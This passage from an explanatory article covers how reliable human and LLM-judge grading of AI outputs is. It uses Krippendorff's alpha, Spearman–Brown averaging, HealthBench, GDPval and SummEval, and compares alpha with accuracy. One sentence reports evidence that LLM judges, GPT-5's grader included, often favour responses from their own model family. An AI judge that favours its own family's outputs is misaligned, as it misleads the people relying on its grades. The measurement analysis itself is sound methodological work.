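In their example, three experts watched a video of a person moving rubber blocks between two compartments and recorded when each grasp and release happened. The averages of their 300 times became the reference data. The researchers then simulated 4,900 evaluators by adding errors to these times, with a different combination of random error and systematic error, always in the same direction, for each evaluator. For each one, they calculated the percentage error and alpha against the reference. They drew a curve of the worst error at each level of alpha and used it to find the alpha needed to keep errors acceptable.

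The resulting minimum was far stricter than 0.8. All the new human evaluators had alphas above 0.9, but the new threshold rejected one whose errors were relatively large. Alpha was probably high despite these errors because event times are spread across a whole video, so two random times are usually far apart and even careless timing looks good by comparison.

The method needs a numerical result, and the researcher must be able to say how much error in it is too much. It also depends on the simulated errors being realistic, and Beckler and colleagues assume they are normally distributed. The reference doesn't have to be correct, because it is only the starting point for the simulation.

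The company can apply the same idea to its decisions about clarity. Suppose one grader scores each answer, and the scores follow the variance model for interval alpha, with normally distributed quality and errors. The company might use the scores to decide which of two answers is clearer. It might also use them to decide which of two models writes more clearly, based on 200 answers from each, when the models truly differ by 0.3 standard deviations of answer quality. These are the chances of a wrong decision:

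| Alpha | Wrong about two answers | Wrong about two models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 15% | 0.4% |
| 0.667 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 0.40 | 28% | 3% |

An alpha of 0.40 may be high enough for comparing the models, because random errors largely cancel out over 200 answers. But they cancel only if they are independent and the same people grade both models, so that any harshness in their grading affects both equally. Even 0.80 may be too low for a decision about a single answer.

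## What alpha shows when people grade model outputs

The error rates in the last table apply to single grades. People who evaluate AI models often average several grades for each answer. Many also test an LLM judge, a language model that grades in place of a person, by comparing its scores with that average. Alpha describes the reliability of one grade, so it must be converted before it applies to the average or to the judge.

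### How much experts agree about AI outputs

In HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, physicians judge whether a model's reply meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these yes-or-no grades, given by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs a reply with one of 34 criteria, and nearly all cases have exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and 77% of their grades were passes.

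These figures are enough to estimate alpha. Two grades drawn at random would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time, so nominal alpha is about 1 − 22.5/35.4 = 0.36. Even this estimate is too high, because it pools 34 criteria, some much easier to meet than others. Differences between criteria account for 15.8% of the variance in the grades. Removing these differences lowers expected disagreement to about 30% and alpha to roughly 0.25.

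*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.512. Raw agreement is slightly lower than the 77.5% in the original, but kappa is much higher because chance agreement was 50% for the Japanese items and about 65% for the original ones, where passes were far more common.

GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, covers professional work such as legal documents and engineering designs. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. They score the comparison 1 if they prefer the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) defines the agreement between two scores as one minus the difference between them. By this measure, agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between an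 automated grader and experts.

Patwardhan and colleagues do not correct for chance, arguing that alpha and similar statistics are "less directly applicable" because the scores are ordinal. But alpha accepts any distance function, including the one they use, the difference between two scores. With that function, observed disagreement is 0.292. Expected disagreement can't exceed about 0.5, its value when half the scores are 0 and half are 1, so alpha is at most about 0.42. If experts preferred the human's work four times out of five and there were no ties, expected disagreement would be 0.32 and alpha would be 0.09. GDPval's agreement figures are highest for the weakest models, whose work experts seldom prefer. Skewed scores would produce that pattern even if the experts were no more reliable on those comparisons.

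### The reliability of an average

The variance model for interval alpha supplies the conversion. If k people grade an answer and their errors are independent, averaging leaves the item effect unchanged and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

R_k = kα/(1 + (k − 1)α)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With an alpha of 0.40 and five graders, it gives 2/2.6 = 0.77.

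Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on a well-known data set in which 13 people rate the similarity of 353 pairs of words. Researchers use only the average rating for each pair. Wong and Paritosh had two new groups of workers rate the same pairs, and each group gave 13 ratings per pair. Alpha was 0.574 when they compared one rating per pair from each group and 0.940 when they compared the averages of 13. The formula predicts 0.946 for the averages.

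The formula applies to averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. With six graders per answer, researchers can still measure the reliability of a three-person vote directly. They split the graders at random into two panels of three, take the majority vote in each panel, and compute alpha between the two sets of votes. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both single-grade alpha, which describes the grading process, and R_k, which describes the averages that people use. They leave open whether the usual cut-offs should apply to R_k.

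Averaging makes each answer's score more reliable, but it is a poor way to spend a grading budget if the aim is to compare models. Suppose the company can afford 1,000 grades for each model, and alpha is 0.40:

| Answers per model | Graders per answer | Reliability of an answer's average | Equivalent number of error-free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.40 | 400 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.57 | 286 |
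| 200 | 5 | 0.77 | 154 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.87 | 87 |

The last column shows how many perfectly graded answers would estimate the model's average equally well. Grading more answers helps more than grading the same answers again, because it averages out differences between answers as well as grading errors. Comparing two models therefore takes more grading when agreement is low. The company still needs several grades on some answers to measure alpha, and several grades per answer to draw any conclusions about individual answers or to test an LLM judge.

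### The highest correlation a judge can reach

Suppose an LLM judge knew the item effect of every answer exactly. Its scores would still not match people's grades, because those contain error. Its correlation with the average of k graders would be

√R_k

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, uses this ceiling and credits it to a 2026 paper by Cumlin. With an alpha of 0.40, the ceiling is √0.40 = 0.63 against a single grader and √0.77 = 0.88 against the average of five. A correlation of 0.55 with one grader is therefore close to the best possible result, while 0.55 with the average of five leaves a lot of room for improvement. (A judge can exceed the ceiling if its errors resemble those of the particular graders, for example because it learned from their earlier grades.)

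The ceiling also explains a common mistake in comparing judges with people. If people's grades have an alpha of 0.40, two people correlate with each other at about 0.40, but one person would be expected to correlate with the average of five others at √0.40 × √0.77 = 0.55, where 0.77 is the reliability of that average. A judge that correlates with the average at 0.55 therefore does only as well as a sixth person would be expected to, though it may look better than a human if its 0.55 is compared with the 0.40 between two people.

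In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared three people and five LLM judges who graded 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. On task quality, a criterion covering requirements that graders could check, a judge and a person correlated at 0.418 on average, and two people at 0.474. The judges' correlation with the average of the three people was 0.519, which is higher than the correlation between two people only because the average is a less noisy target. The formula gives the same figure, since the average of three graders has a reliability of 0.730 and 0.418 × √(0.730/0.474) = 0.519. For a fair comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues hold out one person and score both that person and the judge against the average of the other two.

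### Averaging doesn't remove shared bias

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that graders' errors are independent. If all the graders prefer long answers, that shared preference counts as part of the item effect, so it raises alpha and averaging doesn't remove it. With more graders, the average gets closer to what this kind of grader thinks, which may be wrong.

Narayanan shows how far apart two reliable averages can be, using SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For coherence, the reliability of the average is 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so the ceilings for a judge are about 0.89 and 0.91.

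An open-weight LLM judge, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, correlated at 0.55 with the experts' averages and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' averages predicted the crowdworkers' just as badly, so the judge did not cause the low correlation with the crowd. Judges from the same family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, correlated at 0.13 to 0.55 with the experts but never above about 0.05 with the crowd.

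The crowdworkers weren't grading at random, since one worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Their ratings depended partly on which article was being summarized but hardly at all on which system wrote the summary. The system accounted for about 1% of the variance in their averages, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The crowd's averages, however reliable, would have been almost no help in ranking the 16 systems.

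SummEval's published alphas, 0.49 for the crowdworkers and 0.41 for the experts' first round, would not have revealed that the two panels disagreed with each other. The experts then rated the summaries again after seeing each other's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71, but these second ratings were not independent. Narayanan does not say that either panel is right. The panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, and we can't tell from the data which difference mattered.

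The company can run a similar check on its own grades by calculating the share of the variance in the average grades that comes from the model that wrote the answer. If the share is near zero, either the models are about equally good or the graders are responding to something else.

LLM judges can have their own biases. GDPval's automated grader, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it graded work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own responses. Averaging several runs of the same grader would not remove such a preference.

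### Judges that agree with each other

Researchers often run several LLM judges and take their agreement as a sign that the scores are sound. Mukherjee and colleagues measured agreement among judges, among people, and between the two. These are the average correlations for the 1,182 answers. The last column is a calculation from the other three:

| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Limit with endless averaging |
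|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

On the first two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, judges agree with each other about as much as people do, but they agree with people much less. The gap is smaller for task quality.

The last column divides the correlation between a judge and a person by the geometric mean of the other two correlations, much as Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo did for pools of human graders in different cities. The result estimates how well the average of a very large panel of judges would correlate with the average of a very large panel of people. It would be 1 if judges differed from people only through random error. The limit of 0.58 for linguistic acceptability means that the judges share a view of what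 is acceptable that differs from the one people share. Adding judges of the same kind would not close that gap, and Mukherjee and colleagues also found that panels of judges converge on the judges' shared view.

Repeated scores from a single judge are even weaker evidence, because they show only stability, which Krippendorff ranks as the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score each response five times and treated the five scores as if they came from five graders. When its instructions included written criteria and a reference answer, alpha was 0.908 and the correlation with human scores was 0.666. With neither, alpha was still 0.896, but the correlation fell to 0.487. GPT-4o is an old model now, but the same problem applies to newer ones, because a judge can repeat the same misreading every time.

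Skewed grades are also a problem when measuring agreement between judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports several cases in which judges agreed on most verdicts, yet their chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative. As with the company's skewed batch, such a low coefficient may only mean that the sample was too one-sided to test the judges.

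### Clearer rubrics, same distance from people

If judges disagree because a criterion is vague, rewriting it should help. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea in October 2026 with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They fixed their hypotheses and analyses before running the evaluation. Their procedure works as follows:

1. A model splits each grading rubric into smaller clauses.
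2. The five judges apply every clause to a development set, which Han and Kim keep separate from the test data.
3. A model rewrites the clauses on which the judges disagree most, without seeing any human grades.
4. The judges grade the test data with the new rubric.

As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of the other clauses.

On a sample of SummEval, alpha among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 with the new rubric, a gain of 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting the control clauses produced almost none of this gain. Agreement with the experts did not improve. Han and Kim measured it with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, which changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021).

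On the other two data sets, HealthBench and a set of graded dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the study's criteria. On HealthBench, the judges' alpha was about 0.37 with either rubric. The procedure changed only five of the 34 rubric criteria, and those five covered 15% of the test cases, so it had little chance of showing an effect.

Averaging explains part of the SummEval result. With an alpha of 0.577, the average of five judges already has a reliability of 0.87, and an alpha of 0.646 raises this to 0.90. If the new rubric had only removed random error, the panel's correlation with the experts should have risen by less than 2%, or about 0.01, well within the study's margin of error. Han and Kim point out that they did not test for equivalence, so "no detectable change" doesn't mean no change. The result is still a problem for anyone who uses alpha to choose between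 rubrics. A gain of 0.069 in alpha would look like real progress, but it came with at most a small improvement in agreement with people, and possibly a slight loss.

Han and Kim's explanation is that a procedure without human grades has no information about which reading of a clause the human graders had in mind. Suppose a rubric asks whether a summary covers the "important points". One judge takes this to mean the points the article spends most space on, and another takes it to mean the points a reader would most want to know. Rewriting the clause to specify the first reading makes the judges agree, but if the human graders had the second in mind, the judges now all make the same mistake. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find the ambiguous clauses, and a small set of human grades or the graders' original instructions to decide how to rewrite them.

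The study has other limits. Three of the five judges and the model that rewrote the clauses were Claude models, and this setup may favour wordings that Claude models read in the same way. The human grades also contain error.

### Agreement with a reference is not accuracy

Some studies compute alpha between a judge and a set of reference grades and treat the result as the judge's accuracy, but the two can differ. In one example, the reference grades for 100 answers contain 90 passes and ten fails. Judge X catches two of the ten fails and makes no other mistakes. Judge Y catches all ten but also fails eight good answers. Both judges are 92% accurate, but alpha is about 0.29 for X and 0.67 for Y.

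| | Answers correct | Bad answers caught | Good answers failed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 92% | 2 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0.29 |
| Judge Y | 92% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 90 | 0.67 |

Both judges grade 92 answers correctly, but their alphas differ greatly. X passes nearly everything, which lowers expected disagreement, so its eight mistakes lower its alpha more. Alpha also treats the judge and the reference as interchangeable. If the reference contained two fails and the judge failed those two plus eight good answers, alpha would again be 0.29, although this judge is too strict and X is too lenient. When one set of grades is the standard, the numbers of bad answers caught and good answers failed are more useful than any single coefficient.

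In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 46 LLM configurations on 150 invented interviews with refugees. Each configuration named the speaker's main unmet need, such as food, education or physical safety. Two experienced people had coded the same interviews with an alpha of 0.938, and a third settled the 5.3% of cases on which they differed. Marston and colleagues calculated each configuration's alpha against these final answers and, using the customary cut-offs, classed 32 as reliable (0.80 or higher), six as tentative (0.67 to 0.79) and eight as unreliable.

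They also counted how often the models were right and how they were wrong. Here are five of the models in the reliable group:

| Model | Alpha | Matches the reference | Names a need unconnected to the interview | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.899 | 90.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.899 | 87.5% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.876 | 88.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.876 | 86.3% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
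| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.853 | 87.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.4 and o4-mini have the same alpha, but GPT-5.4 is right more often. Claude Opus 4.6 is right as often as o4-mini, but its alpha is 0.046 lower. Alpha and accuracy differ partly because each model read every interview seven times, and alpha uses only the model's most common answer, while the accuracy percentages seem to count all seven. Another reason is that alpha treats an unusable answer as a missing grade, so failing to answer carries no penalty.

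Nominal alpha also counts every mismatch equally. GPT-oss-120b and GPT-5.4-mini have the same alpha, but GPT-5.4-mini was six times as likely to name a need unconnected to the interview. In most of the other mistakes, the models named a need that the speaker described as important but that wasn't the main one. An aid worker could more easily accept those mistakes.

Marston and colleagues looked closely at 14 of the reliable models and found that six had trouble recognizing discrimination. When a speaker was turned away from a clinic because of who they were, for instance, these models tended to record a need for medical treatment instead. Only 19 of the 150 interviews were about discrimination, so a model could get many of them wrong and still pass the 0.80 cut-off.

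Marston and several colleagues work for the organization behind KoboToolbox, which offers AI-assisted coding of such data. One of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, also wrote the interviews. Neither fact affects the comparison between alpha and the other columns, but real interviews may be harder to classify than generated ones.

### Hiding a machine among human graders

Another approach uses no reference. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replace each human grader in turn with an LLM and recalculate alpha. If alpha hardly changes, they conclude that the LLM can stand in for a person. They set the margin for a small change at a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

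They tried this with GPT-4o mini on two data sets:

| Data | Graders in the group | All human | One replaced by the LLM | One replaced by random grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie ratings | 19 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 |
| Truth of political statements | 43 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 |

The LLM passed their test on the movie ratings and failed it on the political statements, even though alpha barely moved in either case.

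The last column shows the weakness of the method. Replacing a person with random grades lowered alpha by only 0.008 for the political statements. With k graders, a single grader takes part in 2/k of all pairs on average, and the remaining pairs are still between people. If the replacement grades at random but uses each grade as often as the others do, alpha falls from α to about

α(1 − 2/k)

One random grader in a group of five lowers an alpha of 0.40 to 0.24, but in a group of 43, alpha would only fall to 0.38. The effect is inversely proportional to the number of graders, as He and colleagues derive. This is partly why Xie and colleagues' overall alpha hardly changed when they added an LLM to their panel. Pooling seven criteria also helped hide the effect.

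The test has two further problems. It treats each bootstrap resample as a separate observation, so drawing more resamples can make the result look more certain without any new data. Also, the people in both data sets hardly agreed with each other, so an LLM could look like another grader without agreeing with anyone in particular. That may be acceptable for movie ratings, which are a matter of taste, but not for judging whether political statements are true.

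Comparing only the pairs that include the LLM avoids the dilution. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) averages the kappas between an LLM and each person, then compares the result with the average kappa between people, which was 0.801. An LLM counts as human-like if its average is within one standard deviation of that figure, and those that passed had averages from 0.781 to 0.816. An LLM that agreed with people unusually well would fail, so the test measures resemblance to a typical grader and can't show whether the people were right.

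### Is disagreement information or error?

The formulas so far treat disagreement as error, and many projects try to remove it by training their graders, letting them see each other's grades, or having someone settle the differences, as Marston's team did. Other researchers argue that disagreement on subjective criteria is information about the answer, which is lost when only a single final grade is kept. If four in ten customers would find an answer confusing, a company would want to know that rather than see the answer graded "clear". Borgohain and Mariathas add that keeping all the grades helps benchmark users distinguish a model's wrong answer from one that a minority of physicians agreed with.

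Their HealthBench data allow a partial test of the two views. In a separate process, physicians had labelled many of the conversations by type of uncertainty:

| Type of conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself gives no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

If disagreement mainly reflected real differences of medical opinion, it should be higher where medicine has no clear answer. It isn't. It doubles where information is missing, which the authors of a benchmark could fix by adding it. That supports the view that disagreement is a flaw, although the flaw is in the question and not in the physicians. (The exception is a benchmark that tests whether a model asks for missing information, where the gap is there on purpose.)

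But these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so neither view accounts for most of it. A few harsh or lenient graders don't explain it either, since differences between physicians account for just 2.4% of the variance in the grades. The rest is specific to the combination of physician and case. It could come from a considered judgement that the physician would repeat next week or from a passing lapse, and nobody can tell which because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined the same difficult biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians grading AI replies are similar, a large part of their disagreement is error.

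The most direct way to tell stable differences of opinion from inconsistent grading is to have the same people grade some answers again. If A passes an answer and B fails it, and both give the same grades a month later without remembering their first ones, their disagreement is stable and worth keeping. If graders often change their minds, averaging their grades is the right approach.

Treating disagreement as information also takes more graders than most benchmarks have. A split between two graders is weak evidence of a divided population, because two physicians will split 18% of the time on a reply that 90% of physicians would pass. Even with ten graders, the estimated pass rate for a reply that half of physicians would pass has a margin of error of about plus or minus 30 percentage points. Two grades per case are enough to estimate how common disagreement is overall, but not to identify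 which replies are controversial.

Which view is right also depends on the criterion. The dose in a reply is either correct or not, so if graders disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong and a third person should check. But how reassuring a reply is depends on the reader, and forcing graders to agree would hide real differences between readers. The company has one criterion of each kind, so it could settle disagreements about accuracy by checking the facts and keep the separate grades for clarity.
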